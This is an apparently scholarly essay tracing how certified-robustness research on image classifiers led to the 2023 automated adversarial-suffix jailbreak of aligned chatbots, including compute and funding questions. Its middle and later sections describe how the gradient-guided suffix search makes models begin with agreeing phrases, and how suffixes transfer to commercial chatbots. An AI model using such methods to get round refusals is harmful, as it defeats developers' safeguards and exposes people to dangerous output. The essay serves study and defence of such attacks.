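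By October 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote, the best deterministic score on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 had risen by over 50% within a few years. They meant a relative rise, which would bring the score to about 77% if it started from the 51% of 2020. Leino still put the score at about 60% in January 2023, so much of the increase must have come during that year. Mangal and colleagues were describing their own line of work and wanted to encourage more of it, so they may have chosen a starting point that made the rise look larger. Even so, their claim indicates that progress had not stopped.

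Five of the chatbot attack's six authors had recently published on certificates, Carlini and Kolter thirteen months before the attack and Zou, Wang and Fredrikson only six months before it. If stalled progress on certificates drove them to language models, they switched very soon after getting some of their best results.

### Did theory rule out further progress?

Scores can keep rising for a while even if a theorem shows that they must eventually stop. Researchers proved limits on both smoothing and Lipschitz bounds, but each limit leaves a way to make further progress.

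The limit for smoothing depends on the dimension d, the number of values in a picture. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, an ℓ2 certificate of radius R protects against an ℓ∞ attacker only up to R/√d, which gave the earlier figure of three quarters of a brightness step. Kumar, Levine and colleagues proved in 2020 that changing the kind of noise hardly helps, because for a broad class of noise distributions, the largest ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

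Cohen and colleagues had anticipated part of this worry. Larger pictures can tolerate more noise, because a person or a network can average neighbouring pixels and still recognize the subject. They proved that doubling a picture's height and width allows twice the noise and twice the ℓ2 radius. But the picture then has four times as many values, so √d also doubles and the ℓ∞ radius, which is the guarantee for each pixel, stays the same. The limit is serious for protection against the ℓ∞ attacks of the frog example, but much less so for ℓ2 certificates, where scores were rising.

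Leino found a different kind of limit on Lipschitz certificates. Most networks in this field are piecewise linear, so their outputs consist of flat pieces joined at edges, and their decision boundaries have sharp corners. The points exactly ε away from a sharp corner form a curve, but the boundary of the region a Lipschitz certificate covers on such a network can only be made of flat pieces. Because the two don't match, the method fails to certify some points that are safe.

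Leino worked out how bad this could get with a thought experiment. Let d flat walls meet at right angles, and consider the small cube of width ε just across the corner. A Lipschitz certificate covers none of the cube, but only the points within ε of the corner are really unsafe, and they make up a fraction of it equal to

π^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) × 2^d),

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions the unsafe fraction is 79%, so the certificate wastes little. In ten dimensions it is about a quarter of one percent, and almost every point the method rejects is safe. A picture has thousands of dimensions, although real boundaries need not have corners as extreme as these.

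He did not conclude that the approach was finished. A larger network can imitate a curve with many small flat pieces, but this uses up capacity. He also proved that the problem vanishes for networks that can produce real curves. Any decision boundary produced by a function with a finite Lipschitz constant can also be produced by one for which the certificate finds every safe point. He recommended that researchers develop smooth replacements for the ReLU.

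Mangal and colleagues used this result to argue against a common belief that accuracy and robustness must conflict. If images with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, a classifier can in principle label them all correctly and be robust within ε. Earlier researchers had found that the standard datasets meet this condition at the usual radii, so perfect certified accuracy is possible on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't establish whether anyone can train a network to reach it.

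### Did anybody use the certificates?

The evidence for the third kind of stalling, a lack of users, is much stronger. Mangal and colleagues had good reason to report wide use of certified defences if they could, but they conceded in their introduction that these defences "are not widely adopted". Several of the same people had said much the same in the attack paper three months earlier.

Each method had a drawback that would make a company reluctant to use it. A driverless car cannot wait 110 seconds for smoothing to certify a camera image. A Lipschitz certificate takes almost no computation after training, but in 2021 the CIFAR-10 classifier that came with it made more than four times as many mistakes as an ordinary one. Certifying a company's existing model was also impractical. Mangal and colleagues reported that the best methods for networks trained without certification in mind could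 need up to five minutes per image, even on a small network. They concluded that certificates are useful mainly for networks trained for them from the start.

In return, the user got protection against very small changes. The standard CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. Wong and Kolter recognized early on that real attackers would not keep to such limits. They pointed out that other researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses and image classifiers with rotated pictures, and neither change fits in a small norm ball. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, they and their colleagues suggested that working out which changes a network should withstand might matter even more than finding better architectures.

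### Are the certificates worth having?

Mangal and colleagues took up this question in October 2023. Six of the eight worked at Carnegie Mellon, and several had invented the Lipschitz methods they recommended. They treated robustness within a norm ball as a minimum requirement. A network that fails within a tiny ball is plainly unfit for security-sensitive work, though one that passes may still have other faults. A second network that judges whether two pictures look alike could not replace the ball, because an attacker could fool that network too. Some researchers had also adapted norm-ball methods to rotations by limiting the angle of rotation instead of the change in pixels.

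They also explained what certificates guarantee when a classifier is in use. If pictures with different labels are far enough apart, no attacker who stays within the radius can push average accuracy below the certified accuracy. They proved that if a network answers only when it can produce a certificate, no picture that gets an answer is an adversarial example.

Cullen and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne and Australia's defence research agency, seem to deny that. They argue that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has already tampered with a picture, because adversarial examples can be certified too. They warn that certificates may amount to "security theater" if users take the word "guarantee" at face value.

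Both are right, because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose a network certifies its answers at a radius of 0.5, and an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign until the network classifies it as a speed limit. If the attacker changed the picture by only 0.4, the network can't certify the wrong answer, because the original picture lies within 0.5 of the altered one and has a different label. Mangal and colleagues proved this case. But if the attacker changed it by 1.2, the altered picture may lie well inside the region that the network labels as speed limits, and the wrong answer can receive a valid certificate. The network's owner sees only the altered picture and can't measure how far it is from the original.

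Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds when the attacker stays within the certified radius, but they doubt that a user can know whether the attacker has done so. They also note that many certified radii are still too small to rule out changes that people cannot see. That is a serious problem for the theory that the radius covers everything a person would overlook, because it means a certificate can miss some of the invisible attacks it was meant to cover.

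They also object that publishing a certificate can make the search for an adversarial example more efficient, because an attacker can learn from it which nearby pictures are not worth trying. This objection is easier to meet. Cullen and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy of keeping certificates from people who have no legitimate reason to see them, but this makes certificates less useful as a public assurance.

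They also consider the reply that some protection is better than none, and answer that a false sense of security may lead people to neglect other precautions. This is possible, but they give no example, and with so few users there can't have been many opportunities for it to happen. Their practical complaints are more convincing. They write that research on certificates has remained at a low level of technology readiness. Researchers rarely compare the drawbacks of different kinds of certificate on the same terms, and a buyer can't easily tell what a radius of 2 means for their own data. They suggest building shared, audited software, as specialists in data privacy have done.

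Cullen and colleagues (2025) don't claim that the proofs are wrong or that the scores have stopped rising, and the full title of their paper includes the word "yet". They agree with Mangal and colleagues (2023) that certificates lack users. Of the three ways certificates might have stalled, this is the one that both critics and defenders accept. But it does little to explain the timing of the attack on chatbots, because companies weren't using certificates in 2018 or 2021 either, and these researchers kept improving them.

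## Why did an automated attack on aligned language models succeed in 2023?

Text was awkward to attack while these researchers were certifying image classifiers. It became a much better target once developers began training chatbots to refuse requests.

### Why text had been a poor target

A picture is easy to attack because its pixel values can change gradually, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps and still have a picture. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Nothing lies halfway between "frog" and "truck", so an attacker can only swap one token for another. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it is a poor guide to a swap. Trying every possibility is also hopeless, because a list of 30,000 tokens allows about 24 billion trillion different five-token strings.

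A language model first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers can change gradually, and Zou and colleagues found it relatively trivial to attack a model by adjusting them directly. But a public chatbot accepts only text, and Kolter explained in December 2023 that a successful set of numbers almost never matches any real token and is very hard to turn back into words.

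The other difficulty was deciding what counted as an attack. Changing a word, unlike changing a pixel, is always visible and may change the right answer. If someone replaces "dull" with "delightful" in a film review and a classifier then labels the review favourable, the classifier is correct. Researchers therefore allowed only changes that kept the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms. Gibberish was useless as an attack because it has no correct label.

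Refusal training removed this second difficulty. If a developer decides that a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, nothing a user adds to the request should change that. An attacker can therefore add any text, and the model has failed if it then gives the instructions. Zou and colleagues called this threat model "substantially more clear-cut" than those of other attacks.

| | Image classifier | Text classifier | Aligned chatbot |
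|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change any pixel, within the norm ball | Change words, if the meaning stays the same | Add any text to the request |
| Reason for the limit | The picture should look the same to a person | The correct label should stay the same | None needed, since the model should refuse anyway |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A wrong label | An answer the developer wanted the model to refuse |
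| What people argue about | Whether the ball is the right size and shape | Whether the meaning really stayed the same | Whether the answer is really harmful |

Unlike the norm ball, the rule for chatbot inputs needs no radius and is not a stand-in for anything else. But it is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded, because someone has to judge whether a chatbot has complied, whereas anyone can check whether a label is wrong. Zou and colleagues noticed that the added text might withdraw the request and ask for a joke instead, in which case the model would agree without doing any harm. A model might also promise instructions and then produce useless ones.

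The new threat model also made robustness much harder to prove. A certificate covers only a small region around one input, and an attacker who may add anything is not confined to such a region.

### The month before

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether existing methods could attack chatbots through text. The paper came out a month before the attack that Carlini and Nasr published with the Carnegie Mellon groups.

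In one test, two automated methods could each add up to thirty tokens to a harmless conversation, and an attack succeeded if the model then produced a chosen piece of toxic text. The stronger method, ARCA, succeeded at best 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model, and 61% on LLaMA. Neither model had safety training. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained against harmful output, its best rate was 8%. The weaker method never exceeded 16% on any model.

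Carlini had spent years breaking defences that looked strong only because the attacks on them were weak, so he and his co-authors checked whether the safety training had worked or the attacks were too weak. They built puzzles that they knew had solutions. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama" after the word "Barack", but if an earlier square bracket is still open, it may close the bracket instead. The researchers used brute force to find opening text that led to such rare continuations, then tested whether each attack method could find opening text with the same effect.

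ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and the other method 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31% and the other method just under 10%. The puzzles used GPT-2, which is easier to attack than an aligned model, so the failures against Vicuna were not evidence that Vicuna was robust.

Attacks through pictures, however, succeeded. Some chatbots accept images, which the software converts into the same kind of numbers as word embeddings, so an attacker can follow gradients back to the pixels. Carlini and colleagues used the step-by-step search that Mądry's group had used on classifiers. They tried it on three open systems, one of them in two versions, and it produced the chosen toxic text every time. The changes to the pictures were small, although the set-up did not require them to be.

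If some numbers could make these models misbehave, some words might too. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find those words, but wrote that they could not prove it. They also argued that attacks are useful because they give a lower bound on a network's error when formal verification is impossible. Nobody could get more than a lower bound for aligned chatbots. This reason for attacking models fits the history of the Carnegie Mellon groups, and one of the works that Carlini and colleagues cited on verification was Wong and Kolter's paper on certificates.

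### The attack

Zou and colleagues showed in July that the conjecture was right. They took requests that open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) would refuse, and searched for text to add at the end, called a suffix.

The researchers only made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They did not try to make it write one particular set of instructions, because a harmful request has many possible answers. A model that has begun to agree tends to carry on. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew this, and Carlini and colleagues had seen the same thing with toxic text.

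Because words are discrete, the search uses the gradient only as a guide. For each position in the suffix, the gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacement tokens might help. These estimates are unreliable, so the program tests a selection of promising swaps on the model itself, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Kolter called this "about the simplest thing you could possibly do" with gradients. He had worked a good deal on discrete optimization, but said this problem had little structure for a cleverer method to exploit.

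The researchers also looked for a single suffix that worked for many requests and on several models. Such a suffix was less likely to depend on a quirk of one request or model.

The paper's strictest test required a model to reproduce a given harmful sentence word for word. On Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded for 88% of the sentences, compared with 25% for the best earlier method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 57% and 3%. Two other earlier methods never succeeded on either model. These are the most reliable figures in the paper because the test doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is harmful.

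In another test, the researchers tried one suffix on a hundred requests they had not used in the search. Vicuna complied with 98 of them and Llama-2 with 84. AutoPrompt, the best earlier search method, was published in 2020. When Zou and colleagues gave it the same goal and the same range of requests, it also got Vicuna to comply with 98, but it got Llama-2 to comply with only 35.

So the better search explains the success on Llama-2 and in eliciting exact sentences, but not why Vicuna was so easy to attack. A three-year-old search method was enough to break Vicuna once it had the right goal. The methods that had failed in June had a different and probably harder task, which was to force toxic words into an innocent conversation. In July the user was already asking for the harmful answer, and the suffix only had to prevent the refusal.

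### What was borrowed, and why nobody had done it before

Much of the approach came from research on images. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors used gradients to find the most damaging change to an input. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single pattern could fool a classifier on many pictures, and a suffix that works for many requests uses the same idea. Researchers had also known since 2014 that an adversarial example made for one image classifier often fools another.

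Other researchers had already adapted these ideas to text. HotFlip, a method from 2017, used gradients to choose which token to replace. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues found universal attack strings for language models, and some they made for a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. AutoPrompt added the step of testing several promising swaps before choosing one. It picked a position first and then looked for a replacement there, while Zou and colleagues compared swaps at every position. They described this as a seemingly minor change with a surprisingly large effect.

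None of these parts came from the work on certificates. Kolter's and Fredrikson's groups could instead draw on long practice in looking for worst cases in their image research. Carnegie Mellon University described the methods as similar to those that Fredrikson and colleagues had used on image classifiers in 2020. In the same announcement, Fredrikson said that learning to mount such attacks is often the first step towards a strong defence.

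Since so much was already available, Zou and colleagues asked why earlier attempts had done badly. They suspected that researchers working on text were still thinking about classifiers, where an attack had to preserve the text's meaning and junk text proved nothing. They added that language models had only recently become capable enough for anyone to want to extract harmful answers from them.

They offered this as a guess, but their own results support it. If AutoPrompt could break Vicuna, a working technique had existed for three years. But no chatbot that refused requests had been widely available, so people had little reason to search for gibberish that would stop one from refusing. The explanation fits Llama-2 less well, because AutoPrompt usually failed against it even with the right goal.

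This explanation also fits badly with the June paper, because Carlini and colleagues were attacking aligned chatbots rather than classifiers. They failed even though they did not need their text to make sense. Their search was too weak, their goal was less suitable, or both.

### From open models to ChatGPT

Kolter was not very surprised that the attack worked on models whose parameters his group could inspect, since such attacks had always worked on image classifiers. He was surprised that the same suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots.

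According to Carnegie Mellon University, the group began attacking proprietary chatbots almost by accident. They had broken an open model from Meta, and while they were discussing the result, Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT. "We didn't set out to attack proprietary large language models and chatbots," Fredrikson said. If he remembered correctly, the result that made the paper famous was not the reason they started the project.

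The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model answered in 2023. The researchers had found the suffixes using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco.

| What the model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of two suffixes found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0% |
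| One suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 38.4% | 1.3% |
| Success if any of these suffixes worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the figures in the bottom row, which favor the attack because they measure what an attacker could achieve by trying several suffixes. Any one suffix did worse. The researchers also judged PaLM-2, a Google model, more strictly than the others. Its answers varied between attempts, so they looked at eight and counted a success if any of them complied.

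Even so, an attacker without access to GPT-4's internals could raise its compliance with harmful requests from 8% to about a third with one nearly nonsensical string. As far as Zou and colleagues knew, nobody had previously shown that automatically generated jailbreaks could transfer reliably in this way.

Claude 2 was the clear exception, refusing about 98% of the time on the automated test. The researchers suspected that Anthropic's chat interface was screening requests before they reached the model, and they got one harmful answer by first preparing the conversation by hand. In December, Kolter said that something similar now seemed to protect Claude 1, but he had little confidence in the protection because his team could still break the model with a little manual work. He reasoned, perhaps rightly, that an optimizer should always beat a person, so a failed search only meant that the search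 wasn't good enough yet.

### What happened when other people tried it

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same combinations of source models and tested the resulting suffixes on thirteen open models. They ran each search three times and averaged the results so that one unusually effective suffix could not determine the outcome. Some suffixes transferred to other models, but on average they had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B.

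The suffixes did worst against models that had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, a method called preference optimization. They worked on several models without that training, but transfer to another such model, OpenChat-3.5-7B, sometimes failed. Meade and colleagues found that models trained to refuse by imitating examples looked safe because they refused ordinary harmful requests, but had little protection against optimized suffixes. Preference training protected models much better. Even when the researchers searched for suffixes directly on the preference-trained Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffixes raised its compliance by only four percentage points on average.

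Vicuna had learned by imitation, so the attack's near-total success against it in the 2023 paper is weaker evidence about aligned models in general than it first seemed. But Zou and colleagues had also broken Llama-2-7B-Chat, which did have preference training, on 84 of 100 requests. Meade and colleagues said that their findings did not contradict the original results, some of which they had reproduced, including the transfer to GPT-3.5. They found little transfer to GPT-4. They objected to the belief, which the 2023 paper's title had encouraged, that a suffix from one model would reliably work on any other.

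*JailbreakBench* (2024), a shared set of requests and tools for comparing attacks, also tested the attack. It succeeded on 80% of requests to Vicuna and 3% to Llama-2. Suffixes developed on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 4% to GPT-4. *JailbreakBench* attributes the lower figures to harder requests and a stricter judge.

An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge, the method used to decide whether the attack worked. Some researchers checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. *JailbreakBench* compares a judge of this kind, taken from the 2023 attack, with three human experts on 300 examples. The judge agreed with the experts' majority verdict only 56% of the time and counted almost two thirds of the harmless examples as successes. A large language model with suitable instructions agreed with the experts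 about 91% of the time.

But a lenient judge can't fully explain the 2023 results. It doesn't affect the exact-sentence test, and GPT-3.5 still complied with nearly half the requests under the stricter judge. The low figure for GPT-4 is also hard to compare with the original because the later test used a newer version of the model, and Zou and colleagues had warned OpenAI before they published. The later test also used a separate suffix for each request, found on Vicuna alone, without the feature meant to make suffixes more general.

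*JailbreakRadar* (2024), another comparison of attacks, reports success rates of 44% for GPT-3.5, 36% for GPT-4 and 27% for PaLM-2, again with suffixes from Vicuna. These rates are close to what Zou and colleagues got with one suffix from Vicuna. Estimates for GPT-4 that don't combine several suffixes therefore range from 4% to 36%, so no single estimate is very reliable, but all of these tests reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5.

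### Why did it transfer?

Zou and colleagues had an explanation for the result on GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it in some sense a distilled version of that model, a smaller copy that learned from the original's answers. Researchers on images already knew that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. This would account for the high figure on GPT-3.5 and the low one on Claude 2. It would also mean that Claude 2 was not necessarily more robust, since the researchers had developed their attack on a copy of another company's model.

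They suggested testing this by making similar copies of other chatbots. The revised version of their paper reports a similar test, in which suffixes found on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred better than suffixes from the other source models. But that result is an average over several commercial models. If the suffixes worked better against all of them, Claude's own weaknesses can't fully explain the improvement.

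In his December talk, Kolter admitted that "we actually don't know". He firmly rejected the idea that the models' similar architecture was responsible. He thought that Vicuna's history might matter, but that it could not explain why the attack worked on models with no connection to ChatGPT. His favourite explanation was that all these models had learned from much the same internet text. Ilyas and colleagues, in Mądry's group, had argued in 2019 that image classifiers learn patterns that mean nothing to people but help predict the right label. Different classifiers learn the same patterns, so an attack that exploits those patterns works on all the classifiers. Kolter suspected that strings that look random to a person might likewise mean something to any model trained on internet text.

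Some of the suffixes offered a little support for this because they contained fragments that read like instructions. One fragment resembled a trick that people had already discovered by hand. A fragment that works because of its meaning could plausibly work on any model that responds to that meaning. However, Zou and colleagues warned that other successful suffixes had no apparent meaning.

Two later studies tested parts of these explanations. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) first measured how similar twenty open models were by giving each the same ten thousand harmless prompts and checking which prompts it represented internally as close neighbours. Two models counted as similar if these neighbours mostly matched. They then tried more than ten thousand jailbreak prompts of many kinds on every model. When two models were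 very similar, prompts that worked strongly on one nearly always worked on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so transfer didn't require similarity.

They then made models more similar by training one on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, without showing it how the other responded to harmful requests. In one pair, the measure of similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. In all three pairs they tried, attacks built on the newly trained model became more effective against the model it had learned from. This is almost the experiment that Zou and colleagues had asked for, and the best evidence that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers could have helped the attack. The experiment involved only open models, so it can't show how much that training helped in 2023.

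The results of Angell and colleagues also bring the two main explanations closer together. Their account depends on two models representing text in similar ways. Copying another model's answers can produce that similarity, and learning from the same internet text might too.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, including Kolter, studied how successful suffixes change a model's internal activity. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Earlier work had identified a direction in this activity associated with refusing, found by averaging the activity over many harmful requests and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Suffixes that pushed the activity furthest away from this direction were the most likely to work on new requests. The similarity between a new request and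 the one for which the program had found the suffix made little difference.

Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues compared only this pair, and too few attacks from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded for them to draw statistical conclusions about that direction. They explain fairly well how a suffix defeats a refusal, but not why the same suffix can defeat refusals in models from different companies.

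Results on more recent models are also consistent with the view that attacks transfer better between similar models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that suffixes found on a small Qwen model worked about 25% to 36% of the time on larger models in the same family, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes from Vicuna failed on open models with preference training but worked on GPT-3.5, which also had preference training. The obvious difference is that Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, so the 2023 attack may have worked on ChatGPT partly because the researchers developed it on a free model that imitated ChatGPT.

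## What part did computing power and open models play?

Vicuna, the free model on which Zou and colleagues developed much of their attack, was not released until March 2023. Neither Carnegie Mellon group built it, and Meta had done most of the training behind it. The turn to chatbots may therefore have depended partly on resources that others had built, paid for or given away.

### Studying finished networks

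Two papers illustrate what Kolter's group did in its experimental phase, after universities had fallen behind companies in building the largest models.

Jeremy Cohen, who had led the work on randomized smoothing, also led the first of these studies. Gradient descent, the basic method of training a network, lowers the loss in small steps whose length depends on the step size, η. In theory, the steps should overshoot more and more if the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η. On a simple bowl with curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηa. If η is 0.01 and a is 250, that factor is −1.5, so each step lands on the opposite side of the bottom, 1.5 times as far from it. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the curvature while they trained real networks. It rose to 2/η and stayed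 near that value, while the loss fluctuated but kept falling in the long run. One of their demonstrations used only 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a network with two hidden layers.

In the second paper, *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) predicted how accurately a classifier would label unfamiliar, unlabelled pictures. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, which requires no labels. On many datasets, a network's accuracy on familiar pictures predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones along a straight line. Where this held, agreement between networks followed nearly the same line, and the researchers could estimate accuracy to within about two percentage points. They used 50 already trained networks from a public collection for ImageNet, and at least 150 networks trained by earlier researchers for each of the other main tests.

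Neither project needed a company's budget, but the earlier work on certificates hadn't needed one either. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures on an RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card made for video games, at a rate of about 15 hours per classifier. Leino and colleagues used a similar card two years later. A shortage of computing power may explain why Kolter's group did not build large language models, but it does not explain why the group spent less of its time on certificates.

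### Why the attack needed open models

The models that the attack relied on came out in quick succession:

- 24 February 2023: Meta announces LLaMA and offers its parameters to researchers who apply. Within about a week, someone posts them online.
- 30 March: A group of university researchers announces Vicuna, based on LLaMA.
- May: Another university group releases Guanaco, also based on LLaMA.
- 18 July: Meta releases Llama 2, including a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests.
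- 27 July: Zou and colleagues publish the attack.

Zou and colleagues wrote in a summary of their work that they targeted open models because they could use the parameters to choose the suffix's characters. Computing a gradient requires all the parameters, because the program works backwards through every layer of the network, but a commercial chatbot returns only its answer.

The gradient greatly reduces the search. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of 20 tokens allows about 640,000 single swaps at each step. In the usual set-up, as *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the program uses the gradient to pick 256 promising replacements for each position. That leaves 5,120 swaps, of which the program tests a few hundred. Testing also requires access to the exact probabilities that the model gives to an opening such as "Sure, here is", because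 the program compares them.

The open-weight model GPT-2 had been available since 2019, and researchers had attacked it. But it had not been trained to refuse requests, so there was nothing to jailbreak. In 2023, LLaMA and its descendants gave outsiders the parameters of models that behaved more or less like ChatGPT. Companies already had the parameters of their own chatbots and could have used them to search for jailbreaks earlier.

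Jailbreaking doesn't generally require an open model. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAIR needs only the target's answers. Against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it succeeded on 97% of requests within ten attempts, compared with 73% for ten steps of the gradient search. It also needed about a tenth of the computing to succeed on half of the requests. Ten steps is a very short run for the gradient search, which normally takes hundreds. Even so, researchers could have broken chatbots in 2023 without open models. But the Carnegie Mellon researchers had spent years working with gradients, and their kind of attack required open models.

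### Who paid for the work?

Zou and colleagues thanked the Center for AI Safety for providing computing power for many of their experiments. They also acknowledged funding from the Army Research Office, from the National Science Foundation, and from DARPA, the US military's research agency, together with the Air Force Research Laboratory.

The grants are weak evidence that funders steered anyone towards chatbots. Leino and colleagues had acknowledged the same DARPA and Air Force agreement in 2021 for work on self-certifying image classifiers, so it supported both a certification method and an attack. The dates in the award numbers are also all 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

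Computing power is a more plausible influence. The Center for AI Safety, where Wang worked, opened its cluster in February 2023, the month Meta announced LLaMA. According to the Center's *Compute Cluster*, the machine has 256 Nvidia A100 data-center chips and a team to help its users. Researchers can use it for free, but they must be working on the safety of machine learning or show that their project matters to it. The attack is first on the Center's list of supported work. The list also includes a paper on detecting Android malware, so the Center seems to have interpreted this requirement broadly.

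The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported in its annual review that its computing cluster had about 200 users and had supported 63 projects and 32 papers by November. Of the laboratories that answered its survey, 70% said they could not have done their project on the same scale without the cluster, and the rest said it had sped up their work considerably. But people who receive free computing have a reason to praise it, and the Center does not give the answers of individual laboratories. The survey therefore doesn't show whether the attack depended on the cluster, though the amount of computing the experiments needed gives some indication.

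### What would a certificate have cost instead?

Suppose someone had tried to certify a chatbot with the method Cohen and colleagues used on images in 2019, a vote over 100,000 noisy copies. With text, the noise would consist of random changes to the tokens. Reading a prompt takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, according to the standard approximation that Ehghaghi and colleagues use. For a prompt of 500 tokens and a model with 7 billion parameters, the total is

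2 × 7,000,000,000 × 500 × 100,000 = 7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A chip that sustained 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly half the advertised maximum of an A100, would get through the 100,000 copies in 78 minutes if the model processed each copy once and output a one-word verdict, such as whether to refuse. Generating 100,000 complete answers would take much longer. Even with one-word verdicts, the job takes nearly a thousand times as much computation as certifying one ImageNet photograph.

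The attack also took a lot of computation. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper on defending chatbots, lists the attack's standard settings as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, so the program runs the model 256,000 times for one request. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a request and its suffix usually total 80 to 120 tokens. The table uses the same formula and chip speed for both jobs.

| Job, on a model with 7 billion parameters | Runs of the model | Tokens per run | Operations | Time on one chip |
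|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify one prompt, 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 500 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 78 minutes |
| Certify one prompt, 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 500 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 8 minutes |
| Find a suffix for one request | 256,000 | 100 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 40 minutes |
| Find one suffix for 25 requests | up to 6.4 million | 100 | up to 9 × 10¹⁸ | up to 17 hours |

The second row uses the number of copies in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), a more recent paper on image certificates. The last row is a maximum because Zou and colleagues added the 25 requests gradually.

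Alex Robey reports in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that the original attack program took roughly two hours per request on A100s and similar chips, about three times the estimate in the table. Similar inefficiencies would probably slow a certificate too. The two jobs therefore take about the same computing time, to within a factor of ten, and the certificate could easily take less.

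Attacks and certificates differ more in who has to do the computing, and how often. An attacker computes a suffix once and can then use it on many requests and many models. A company that wanted certificates would have to compute a new one for every prompt, and no user will wait 78 minutes for a chatbot to reply. The company could skip the certificate and take a vote over 100 copies, which would need about five seconds on the same chip, but then it would have no proof for any particular prompt. The computing time is thus a good reason not to deploy certificates of this kind, but a much weaker reason for a researcher not to study them.

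Robey's figure also helps to estimate how much Zou and colleagues needed the Center's cluster. They ran their own search and AutoPrompt, with the same settings, on 100 sentences and 100 requests, one at a time. Doing this for both Vicuna and Llama 2 made 800 runs, which would take about 1,600 hours on one chip. Half of that was for Llama 2, which came out nine days before the paper. Unless Meta had given them the model early, they must have kept about four chips busy day and night to finish in time. A laboratory that shares a few machines could have managed this, though with difficulty. Robey's experiments ran on a cluster of 24 chips, which could have done all 800 runs in about three days.

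The estimate leaves out the shared suffixes, failed attempts and everything the researchers tried before they settled on a method, so the real total was higher. The cluster probably made the work faster and more thorough, but the attack would very likely have existed without it.

### Direction or timing?

Open models explain the date of the attack well. Before the spring of 2023, outsiders could barely run a gradient attack on a chatbot that refuses, and two teams that both included Carlini and Nasr published attempts in June and July. But the popularity of ChatGPT could explain the date about as well, because it also prompted people to build Vicuna, so the two causes can't be fully separated.

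Computing power and open models are a poor explanation for why the researchers moved from certification to attacks. Someone who downloads a model's parameters can certify it, retrain it or study how it works, as well as attack it. The table suggests that certifying a single verdict took no more computing power than attacking it. The obstacle to certification was that the threat model let an attacker add any text, which a bigger cluster would not have changed.

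A lack of resources seems to have influenced how Kolter's group worked, whatever its goal. Baek and colleagues analysed networks that others had trained, and the 2022 ImageNet certificates and the 2023 attack also relied on ready-made models. Such models were as useful for proofs as for attacks, and the group was in the habit of using them before it began working on chatbots.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

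Repeating the attack now takes little computing power. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each experiment on a single data-center GPU, and ten steps of the gradient search on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) used one workstation GPU and models from Hugging Face, a public library of models. A faster version of the search, run for 250 steps per request, broke Vicuna on 54% of requests.

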